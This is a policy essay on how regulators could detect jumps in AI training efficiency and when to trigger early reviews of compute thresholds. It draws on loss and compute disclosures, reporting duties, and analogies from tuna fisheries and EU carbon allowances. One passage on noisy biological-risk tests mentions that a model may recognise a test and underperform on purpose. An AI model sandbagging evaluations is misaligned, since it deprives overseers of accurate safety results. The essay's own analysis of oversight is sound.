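A cap on training compute would have called for a different response. Under MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, V3 would have been illegal, but its published methods could have made smaller, legal runs more capable. A temporary cut to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP would have offset a gain of up to four times beyond the trend. Officials could have raised the cap again after testing the methods, though the cut would have delayed some harmless runs. The right time for the cut would have been the first week of January, when the V3 report was already public and Nvidia's shares had not yet fallen.

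## Detecting an efficiency gain that nobody has announced

Outsiders could check DeepSeek's efficiency because the company published its model and described its methods. The leading American companies usually do neither. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in about February 2026, but the public didn't know until the company chose to release the figures on 22 November. That delay of about nine months is three times as long as the whole out-of-cycle review in the worked example. A regulator that can't count on such disclosures has to rely on indirect signs or require developers to report efficiency gains.

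### What outsiders can measure

Open models are the easiest to study because anyone can run them on text they choose and measure how well the models predict it. But an open model is evidence only of what its own developer can do. If a company makes the gain using secret methods, the gain won't appear in open models until someone else copies or rediscovers those methods.

For closed models, analysts sometimes work backwards from prices. A developer has to cover the cost of running its model, which depends on how many parameters are active on each token. The price therefore gives a rough idea of the model's size, and the size suggests how much data the developer used to train it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had estimated Anthropic's Opus 4 models in this way. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens in all:

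6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic then disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov revised his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This guess fit the same prices if Anthropic's chips did less useful work per second than he had thought. The prices were therefore compatible with estimates that differed by a factor of four, which is more than a year of progress at the threefold rate.

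Benchmark scores are public for most leading models, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many of them into one number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

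These methods can detect a change in capability, but a change in efficiency is harder to detect. A reviewer has to know how much compute was used to train a model, and closed developers rarely publish that figure. If the best score rises faster than expected, the cause could be a better training method or just more compute.

### What only developers can measure

Developers know how much compute each run took, and they can measure pretraining loss. The usual form is log-perplexity, calculated on text that the model hasn't seen:

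log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a log-perplexity of 0.69 in natural logarithms, and a perfect predictor would score zero. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss is available before the later stages of training begin, so it can give an earlier warning than benchmarks.

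Developers can also measure efficiency gains directly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It already has a scaling curve showing the performance its 2025 methods reach at each amount of compute. If, according to the curve, those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, the 2026 methods are about 3.3 times as efficient.

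Part of that gain may exist only because the 2026 run was larger, since some methods help more at scale. Davidson proposes training a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP and comparing it with the curve. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Regulators need this smaller figure to set a compute threshold, because they want to know what a run of a given size can now produce.

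Outside evaluators can have access to a company's internal data and still be unsure how to interpret it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

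### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), said he wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss. OpenAI released its loss figures with the article, and he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase.

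METR's analysis, Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), followed two days later and fitted two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10. The fit leaves out an unreleased model from November that had a lower loss than any released model. Including it would probably have made the recent decline look steeper.

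*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, sets some of OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The figures below come from that article.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
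| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | not known |

The first three rows show the main weakness of loss as a detector: a reviewer who watched only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but a lower score.

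On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's losses. They were measured on different text, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
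| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The table supports this. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.043 a year, about twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the best internal model in November. These rates use only the end points, and they depend on the choice of April as the dividing point. If most of the drop to 0.250 came in the first months of 2026, the rate for the whole year was higher.

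Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that "most of the Claude models we released this year" had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many had used considerably less. The compute figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification by McCandlish. It is less clear whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train larger models that Anthropic distilled into smaller ones.

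The word "most" allows for exceptions. Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably could have too. The statement therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's most capable model falls below California's threshold. However, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, because better algorithms now contribute so much. Anthropic has supported a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP since June.

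### Whether the figures show a breakthrough

Anthropic's statement about compute gives a level, so it can't show how fast efficiency improved. If outsiders thought a model had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and it used 7 × 10^25, they had underestimated Anthropic's efficiency by a factor of about four, but the company may have built up that advantage over several years. A threshold based on the higher estimate would be wrong whether the gain was sudden or gradual.

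The best sign of a recent gain at Anthropic is Opus 5.5. It belongs to a smaller line of models than Fable, yet it had a lower loss than Fable 5, which was released three months earlier. Nesov infers that Anthropic had new pretraining methods equivalent to about three times as much compute. Mythos Preview had already reached Fable 5's loss in April, five months before Opus 5.5. If efficiency ordinarily improves threefold a year, it would improve 1.6 times in five months, and a threefold gain would be well ahead of the trend. If it ordinarily improves tenfold a year, the expected gain would be 2.6 times, which is close to what Nesov infers. The actual gain could also be smaller if Anthropic trained Opus 5.5 for longer or distilled it from a larger model.

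OpenAI's decline is much steeper. Larger training runs may have contributed, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, even though OpenAI didn't say how much compute each model took. GPT-4.5 was a larger model than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is a further 0.115 lower, a drop 4.1 times as large. Suppose that GPT-4.5 used three times as much compute as GPT-4o, and that every further drop of 0.028 also requires three times as much. With unchanged methods, GPT-6.2 would then have needed 3^4.1, or about 90, times GPT-4.5's compute. If each drop of 0.028 instead requires ten times as much compute, GPT-6.2 would have needed about 13,000 times GPT-4.5's compute.

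Both figures are probably too low, because each further drop in loss usually takes more compute than the last. GPT-4 had already used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so even 90 times GPT-4.5's compute would probably be well over 10^27, the level Sacks gave for the leading models. Better methods or better data must therefore have contributed, unless GPT-4.5 was an unusually poor run, which is possible.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the jump mostly reflects OpenAI's own history. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then made a few larger runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but regards it as the explanation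 to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

An algorithmic overhang is a set of better training methods that developers have discovered but not yet used. If efficiency triples each year, a two-year overhang amounts to a ninefold gain. When a developer starts using those methods all at once, the jump looks much like the tenfold breakthrough in the worked example, but the consequences for a threshold differ. If other companies had adopted similar methods as they appeared, a schedule that followed the field's average would already have allowed for them, and OpenAI would only have been catching up.

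A stall before 2026 would also exaggerate METR's ratio by making the earlier rate unusually low. Loss fell by 0.143 from GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 0.057 a year. This average, which spreads the burst over the whole period in which OpenAI may have been accumulating methods, is 2.6 times the earlier rate rather than seven times. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, which METR thinks may explain part of the difference between the two companies' curves.

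The remaining possibility is that the test itself is misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Since every model was tested on the same text, a sample that happened to be easy or hard would tend to be so for all of them, which would shift the whole curve more than bend it. A bigger worry is that the text is all OpenAI code. If later models were trained on more code of that kind, their loss on the test would fall faster than their loss on other text.

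Mowshowitz also raises a concern about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the early part of the curve too flat. It can't explain a decline that began in 2026.

According to Techkoll, METR researchers found no break in early 2026 in either Epoch's capability index or METR's own. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as step-by-step reasoning, and that improving this skill can raise capability scores with little change in loss. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from reasoning before 2026 and mainly from pretraining since. If so, the total could have grown steadily while its sources changed. The indices might also have missed a real break.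 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

On this evidence, OpenAI probably became much more efficient at pretraining in 2026, partly by using methods it had been slow to adopt. It is still unclear whether the whole field had a breakthrough, and Anthropic's milder curve is evidence against one. OpenAI and Anthropic could narrow the possibilities quickly with data they probably already have.

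| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Efficiency breakthrough | New methods beat the previous year's by far more than the trend at the same compute, on many kinds of text |
| Larger runs | Compute per run grew enough to explain the decline on an unchanged scaling curve |
| Delayed improvements | Internal tests from 2024 and 2025 already showed most of the gains; the decline slows once OpenAI has used them up |
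| Artefact | The break shrinks or disappears on a larger and more varied test set |

More than one of these could be true, and gw's account combines delayed methods with larger runs. Reviewers would need to estimate how much each contributed.

### Whether progress comes in jumps

Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 to two changes that help larger runs more, which is a reason to expect jumps. Researchers who tested such a change in small runs might ignore it for years. If a company then used it in a much larger run, most of the benefit would arrive at once. Because the jump can come years after the discovery, a reviewer who looks for a new idea just before the jump may not find one.

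Data seems to improve more gradually. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a published model recipe and a public training dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with many combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent.

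Multiplied together, the gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. That is well below the usual threefold estimate, which is expected if some methods help little in small runs. Patel and Han also warn that the relative sizes of these gains may differ in large models. Careful filtering helps a small model a lot because it has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They think better architectures were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible.

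Even so, a reviewer who looks only at architectures could miss much of the progress. DeepSeek described its model in detail but said little about its data, and data accounts for about two-thirds of the 44-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Data improvements may also speed up. Patel and Han cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past data improvements look like ones automated researchers could find by trial and error.

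Jumps can also happen at one company at a time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist separates the Epoch index by developer. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In an index of the industry's best score, the two companies' changes are combined, so one company catching up could look like a new acceleration.

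A single jump is often hard to tell from a lasting change of pace. A jump calls for one correction to a threshold, while a faster pace also makes the schedule wrong from then on. METR had argued against a jump alone as the explanation for Anthropic's capability scores. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fitted quite well. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks another burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

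### What a review body would need reported

Developers would first have to report the compute of each large run, for example every run above a tenth of the threshold. The report should give separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data, and list any larger model used for distillation. If the developer continued an old run, the report should also identify the earlier model. Nesov thinks both companies continue old runs, in which case some neighbouring points on their graphs are the same model after more training. Without that information, a reviewer could mistake extra compute for a better method.

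Loss needs a common test. Reviewers could keep a large private collection of text, with code, science and several languages, and run each model on it under supervision. They should add new text regularly, in case developers have trained on the old. To remove the effect of different tokenizers, they could divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = −(the sum of log₂ p over all tokens) ÷ (the number of bytes in the text)

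This puts companies' figures in a comparable form, though a company whose training data resembles the test would still have an advantage. Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead of losses because their models had trained on different datasets. A review body would need both losses and benchmark scores. It should set fixed limits on the length of each model's output in the benchmarks, so that gains from longer reasoning don't look like gains from training.

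The most useful report would be Davidson's comparison at constant compute. Every quarter, each leading developer could train reference models with its current methods at 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and compare them with a scaling curve for the previous year's methods. The two runs would cost about $190,000 at DeepSeek's price per operation, which is very little for such a company. Gains from some methods appear only at larger scale and would not show up in these runs, so the developer should also compare its full-size runs with the same curve.

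Quarterly reports seem frequent enough to be useful without being much of a burden, since Davidson thinks companies already measure their progress every few months. Annual reports would be too slow, because at the rate METR found for 2026, OpenAI's loss falls as much in three months as it previously did in 21 months. Companies should also report soon after each large pretraining run ends, without waiting for a release. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, lower than the 0.248 of Fable 5.1, which it released that month.

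Developers won't want to publish all this, and a public report could spread the methods that concern the regulator. The review body could receive the data in confidence and publish only an efficiency index. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to accepting independent evaluators inside their companies, according to 机器之心, and those evaluators could check the figures at their source. But METR's experience at Anthropic shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement in which the company decides what others may read. Officials who have to defend a lower threshold would need to see the redacted evidence themselves.

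Some developers will never report, because they are hiding their runs or work in countries where the review body has no authority. Open models and prices are the main evidence about them. Figures from companies that do report would still help, because they would show how little compute a hidden project might need if it had the same methods.

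## Choosing what triggers an out-of-cycle review

A trigger is an event or measurement that obliges or permits officials to start an out-of-cycle review. When developers report their figures, someone still has to decide whether those figures are alarming enough to start one. Unless the rules already define what counts, officials will argue about the definition while the new training method spreads.

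### What researchers have proposed

Few researchers have proposed a trigger for an early review of a compute threshold, and those who have don't specify how large a change should count. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest. They suggest that regulators adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous best. They would measure performance with a broad suite of tests, since tests for particular dangers can miss unknown ones, and they want a substantial safety margin because testing is still imprecise. But they leave the choice of tests to further research and don't set a minimum reduction in compute. Read literally, their proposal would have regulators adjust the threshold even for a 1% reduction, so they would be adjusting it constantly.

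Most other proposals concern how often to hold routine reviews. Heim and Koessler suggest checking the threshold more often if efficiency gains speed up, but they don't specify what rate of gain should trigger the change. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend regular updates, for example every three or six months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act has no formula for adjusting its threshold automatically.

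Miotti's treaty would set up an international hotline and require governments to report evidence of dangerous AI development. No clause connects these reports to the conference that reviews the cap. MIRI's draft agreement allows emergency changes, but only where waiting would pose a security risk, and whether it would is a matter of judgement.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) finds the same gap in AI rules generally. The main frameworks have procedures for changing them but don't specify what information should prompt a change. The paper doesn't consider this necessarily a defect, because detailed rules can't anticipate every contingency.

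*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) contains the most exact trigger in the literature, though its purpose is to give companies a shared definition of dangerous acceleration in AI research. It proposes that a model crosses the threshold if it causes AI progress to run at least five times as fast as trend for at least three months. To apply this, a reviewer fits a line to a company's past scores on a capability index, then compares the newest model with one released at least three months earlier. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161, and a model released 134 days earlier scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Measured from a model released only two months earlier, progress was 3.29 times as fast as trend, still below the threshold of five.

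Anterola and colleagues take their baseline trend from a fixed period, such as 2024. If the baseline kept including recent results, it would rise with them, and a steady acceleration might never register. They would also prefer to date each model from the end of training, since a company could delay a release to stay under the limit. Both ideas would suit a compute threshold, but the index itself would not, because a company can raise its score by training a larger model, with no gain in efficiency.

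The triggers compared below are illustrations based on suggestions in these works and on rules in other fields. None of the works proposes them in this form.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Data needed | Speed | Likely false alarm | Likely miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The compute needed for a reference capability falls by a set factor | Training compute and test scores for several models | Weeks after an open release; up to three months with quarterly reports | The comparison starts from an inefficient model | The developer keeps the gain secret |
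| A model below the threshold matches one above it | Test scores, and which side of the threshold each model is on | Days or weeks after release | The model above the threshold is old | Only the largest developers use the new method |
| Experts or a government raise an alert | A reasoned case | Possibly days | Hype or lobbying | Nothing public to notice, or reluctance to speak up |
| A safety test or an incident reveals a dangerous capability | Test results or incident reports | After training, perhaps after harm | The danger comes from new tools or a larger run | The test is noisy, or the model underperforms on it |

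A measured fall in compute is the most direct evidence, but it depends on which capability the reviewer chooses. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months. Over six months, these rates imply falls of 1.7-fold and about 500-fold. Few models had reached 88%, which was close to the best accuracy achieved, and the first to do so may have used more compute than necessary. The reference capability should therefore be one that several developers reached some time ago, even though a regulator would rather track the newest and most dangerous capabilities.

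The data for language models are also limited. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* groups models into narrow capability bands and starts from the first model in each band whose training compute is known. There were too few of these starting models to test whether efficiency gains differ between small and large runs. The paper also measures how much capability rises over time at a fixed amount of compute. That figure may be more useful for setting a cap, because it shows what a developer can build just below the cap.

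A trigger based on a model below the threshold matching one above it requires less information, because the reviewer doesn't need exact compute figures. But ordinary progress will eventually produce such a match. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model just below the threshold can match GPT-4 after about eight months. If it improves tenfold a year, that takes less than four months. After that, one model after another will meet the condition. The trigger is more useful if it requires the model above the threshold to be recent, for example a leading model less than a year old. DeepSeek-R1 would have met that condition in January 2025, because it matched OpenAI's o1, which was then a few months old.

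Distilled models can also produce a match. This is still a problem for a reporting duty, because a capable model falls outside the rule. It matters less under a cap, because nobody could legally train a new, larger model to distill from.

Alerts are flexible and potentially fast. Specialists noticed DeepSeek-V3 within days, about a month before the markets reacted. The EU's scientific panel can already send alerts, but they concern individual models and don't start a review of the threshold. Making them do so would be a small legal change, and so would linking Miotti's hotline to an early conference. But governments could also use alerts for other purposes. A country whose companies have fallen behind might call for a lower cap to slow the leaders, and one whose companies have the new method might stay silent. An alert should therefore come with evidence that others can check.

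Of the four triggers, dangerous test results are the closest to what regulators care about, but they usually arrive last. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to re-evaluate a model when its training compute, the compute it uses to answer, or its access to tools changes. These re-evaluations could supply the test results, but each covers only one model. A bad result should lead to a review of the threshold only if the model's training compute was below or close to it, because a dangerous model trained with ten times the threshold's compute doesn't show that the threshold is too high.

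Safety tests are also noisy. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people write biological protocols. Anthropic treated a twofold improvement as the warning level. Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 and Opus 4.5 scored 1.97, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so the rise and the reversal could both be due to chance. A model that recognises a test may also perform worse on purpose. If a score of exactly 2 had automatically triggered a review, one could have been triggered or missed because of random variation.

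### Threefold in six months

An agreement might require a review whenever the compute needed for a reference capability falls more than threefold in six months. This rule could detect unusual gains or trigger reviews constantly, depending on how fast that compute requirement normally falls.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Expected fall in six months | Additional gain that would start a review |
|---|---|---|
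| 3 times | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 6 times | 2.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 10 times | 3.2-fold | None |
| 16 times | 4.0-fold | None |
| 60 times | 7.7-fold | None |

The published estimates that Barnett reports span this table's full range. The trigger works as intended only if the trend is well below ninefold a year. At ninefold, ordinary progress alone produces a threefold fall every six months. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites the threefold annual trend but adds that recent data suggest a much faster one. If so, ordinary progress would keep officials in permanent emergency review.

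Measurement error is a problem even at the threefold trend. The European Commission allows developers a 30% margin when they estimate training compute. If the older model's figure is 30% too high and the newer one's is 30% too low, the measured fall is 1.86 times the true one, and the ordinary 1.7-fold fall looks like 3.2-fold. With the errors reversed, a true fall of 5.5-fold looks like slightly less than threefold. For closed models the error can be much larger, as the fourfold range of estimates for Anthropic's models showed.

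A rule with a six-month window can also miss gradual changes. If efficiency improves eightfold a year, the compute needed falls 2.8-fold in any six months, too little to trigger a review. But under a schedule that assumes threefold progress a year, the cap would be 2.7 times too high after one year and seven times too high after two.

It would be better to drop the window and call a review whenever the compute needed has fallen threefold since officials last set the threshold. Nobody would then have to agree on the trend in advance. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, this rule leads to one review a year. If it falls tenfold a year, reviews come about every six months, and if sixtyfold, about every three months, which are also the intervals that Casper and colleagues suggest for routine updates. A sudden tenfold gain would trigger a review as soon as someone measured it.

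Where the threshold already follows a fixed decline schedule, officials can compare the compute needed with the level the schedule assumes, and call a review when the two differ by a factor of three. If the schedule assumes threefold progress a year and progress keeps to that rate, no review takes place. If progress is tenfold a year, the review comes after about 11 months. That review would be justified even without a breakthrough, because the schedule is wrong. The rule can also trigger a review when progress is slower than assumed. If progress stopped altogether, the cap would be three times too low after a year, and officials should consider raising it.

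### The threefold rule and DeepSeek-V3

Under the six-month version of the rule, the result for V3 depends on the model it is compared with.

| Comparison | Time before V3 | Fall in compute | Equivalent fall in six months | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 months | 11.6-fold | 19-fold | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 21 months | 6-fold | 1.7-fold | No |
| GPT-4, adjusted for V3's better performance | 21 months | 30-fold | 2.7-fold | No |

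The last row uses a guess that GPT-4's methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to reach V3's performance. Even with that assumption, the fall is less than threefold, but it is several times the limit when measured from Llama.

Under the rule, a reviewer should start from the least compute that anyone had used to reach V3's level by June 2024, six months before V3's release. Neither comparison quite does this. Llama 3.1 didn't yet exist in June 2024. GPT-4 was already more than a year old, and averaging over the 21 months between it and V3 could hide a jump in the last six. The most likely candidates for the baseline were closed models such as GPT-4o, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published. To prevent arguments over which baseline to use, an agreement would have to name its reference models in advance and have their developers disclose the compute in confidence.

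Casper and colleagues would also count the compute used to train R1, from which V3 partly learned, and require an itemised report, so that developers can't understate a model's compute by moving work elsewhere. This would reduce false alarms, but it wouldn't have changed the result here, which depended far more on the choice of baseline. R1 took about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, including the model it was built on. With that added, V3's total is still a fifth of Llama's.

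Without the six-month window, the comparison with GPT-4 also triggers a review. The EU's threshold dated from 2023, and by the end of 2024 the compute needed to match GPT-4's performance had fallen at least sixfold.

### When catch rules meet unexpected data

Fisheries regulators have a similar problem because they can't directly observe how large a catch is safe, and governments with fishing fleets dispute the estimates. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) adopted its first automatic catch rule in 2011, after its decision-making broke down over uncertainty about the stock and disagreement about how to assess it. Such a rule turns survey data into a recommended catch limit. Scientists test it on simulations of many plausible fish populations before it is used.

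The rule may be unsafe if the real population behaves unlike any of the simulated ones, so the commissions also have "exceptional circumstances" protocols. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, defines these as events or observations outside the range over which scientists tested the rule.

ICCAT (2023), the commission for Atlantic tunas, set numerical triggers for bluefin tuna. It applies its catch rule every three years, but its scientists check for exceptional circumstances every year. These include a catch at least 20% above the limit, or a combined index of fish abundance, in either the east or the west, that falls outside the middle 95% of the simulated results. Missing data also counts if three of the ten underlying indices are missing in one year, or two are missing for two years running.

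Even if the simulations are perfect, each index will fall outside its range by chance about one year in twenty, so two independent indices will produce a false alarm roughly every ten years. ICCAT can tolerate this because an alarm only requires the scientists to examine the evidence and advise whether to change the catch limit.

CCSBT puts more weight on judgement. Its protocol gives examples of exceptional circumstances but warns that nobody can list them all. Scientists also assess how severe the circumstances are, and they cannot use the process for small adjustments to the catch. In 2012 an aerial survey found very few young fish, which was on the edge of the tested range. The scientists recommended no change, because the rule had performed well in simulations with few young fish, and asked for more analysis. In other years they did find exceptional circumstances, good and bad, but left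 the catch limit alone and recommended collecting new data or developing a new rule.

Frequent alarms may be tolerable when each one leads only to an examination, as CCSBT's have. But a body that has never changed its number after an alarm may also find it hard to do so when it should. Either way, CCSBT's experience suggests that officials can decide to examine a number without also deciding to change it.

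For a compute threshold, researchers could simulate a schedule of reductions under many rates of progress and call a review when the measured rate falls outside the tested range. Anson Ho's 80% interval for efficiency gains runs from 2 to 50 times a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability would fall between 1.4-fold and 7-fold in six months. If that interval were the tested range, a review would require a fall of more than sevenfold. A tenfold breakthrough would qualify, but a threefold one on top of a threefold annual trend would produce a fall of only 5.2-fold and would not trigger a review. The interval is wide because so little is known about the average rate, so better data would allow smaller falls to trigger a review.

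ICCAT's rule on missing data seems especially worth copying. A company that doesn't want a review has an incentive to report late or not at all. If missing reports from several leading developers were themselves a reason for a review, those developers could not prevent one by withholding reports.

### A carbon-price trigger that nobody reached

Companies in the EU's emissions trading system need an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and Article 29a of the directive lets the EU increase the supply of allowances if the price rises too sharply. Under the article's original wording, which survives in British law as part of *Provisions Applying to Aviation and Stationary Installations*, the Commission had to convene a committee immediately if the price stayed above three times the average of the previous two years for more than six months. The EU could then act if changes in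 the market didn't explain the price.

In November 2022, S&P Global reported that the price had never reached that level. The EU's institutions had just agreed on a version that would trigger more easily. The Czech Republic had proposed that the Commission urgently release 50 million allowances if the price reached twice the average of the previous six months and stayed there for more than three months. The version in force since June 2023, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 29a Measures in the event of excessive price fluctuations* (2023), releases 75 million allowances if the six-month average price is more than 2.4 times the two-year average, and nobody has to decide whether the market explains the rise.

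The old trigger required a large rise, a long wait and then a judgement. Each guards against false alarms, but together they made action very unlikely. A six-month wait would be worse for a compute cap, since a developer could finish several training runs in that time.

The formula also wouldn't work for training efficiency without a correction for the trend, because efficiency normally only rises, whereas prices go up and down. If efficiency triples each year, which is the lowest of the common estimates, its average over the latest six months is 3.3 times its average over the two years before, so the 2.4-fold trigger would always be met.

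The number of allowances released is fixed, so officials know in advance the consequences of a false alarm. A fixed cut to a compute cap would be harder to justify, because the right cut depends on the size of the efficiency gain.

### How AI companies decided when to test

Heim and Koessler report that safety policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used a related trigger, effective compute, to decide when to test a model again. Effective compute is the training compute a model would have needed without recent improvements in efficiency. If a policy calls for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a company that adopts a training method ten times as efficient must test again even if its next run uses no more FLOP than the last.

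Effective compute would therefore detect efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, but Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it. It depends on a measure of performance, and researchers disagree about which measure to use and when in a model's development to take it. Loss is easy to measure but is a poor guide to real-world impact. Benchmarks are closer to that impact, but companies can manipulate them. An outside body would also need confidential information about training methods. Heim and Koessler think a standard set of benchmarks might eventually solve this, much as a standard basket of goods lets economists compare incomes.

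For automated AI research, the more recent frameworks use the pace of progress instead. Anterola and colleagues reproduce the wording.

| Company and version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Progress at double the rate expected without AI's contribution, plausibly because AI is automating research |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" after the company uses the model in development |
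| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

How a company defines "double" matters, as Anthropic's wording shows. If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means two years' growth in one year, which is 81-fold rather than 18-fold. Anterola and colleagues reconcile Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's threshold by counting the progress beyond the trend. A year at double speed and three months at five times the normal speed both put AI about a year ahead of trend. By that measure, Mythos Preview's 134 days at 2.66 times the trend amounted to about seven months of extra progress.

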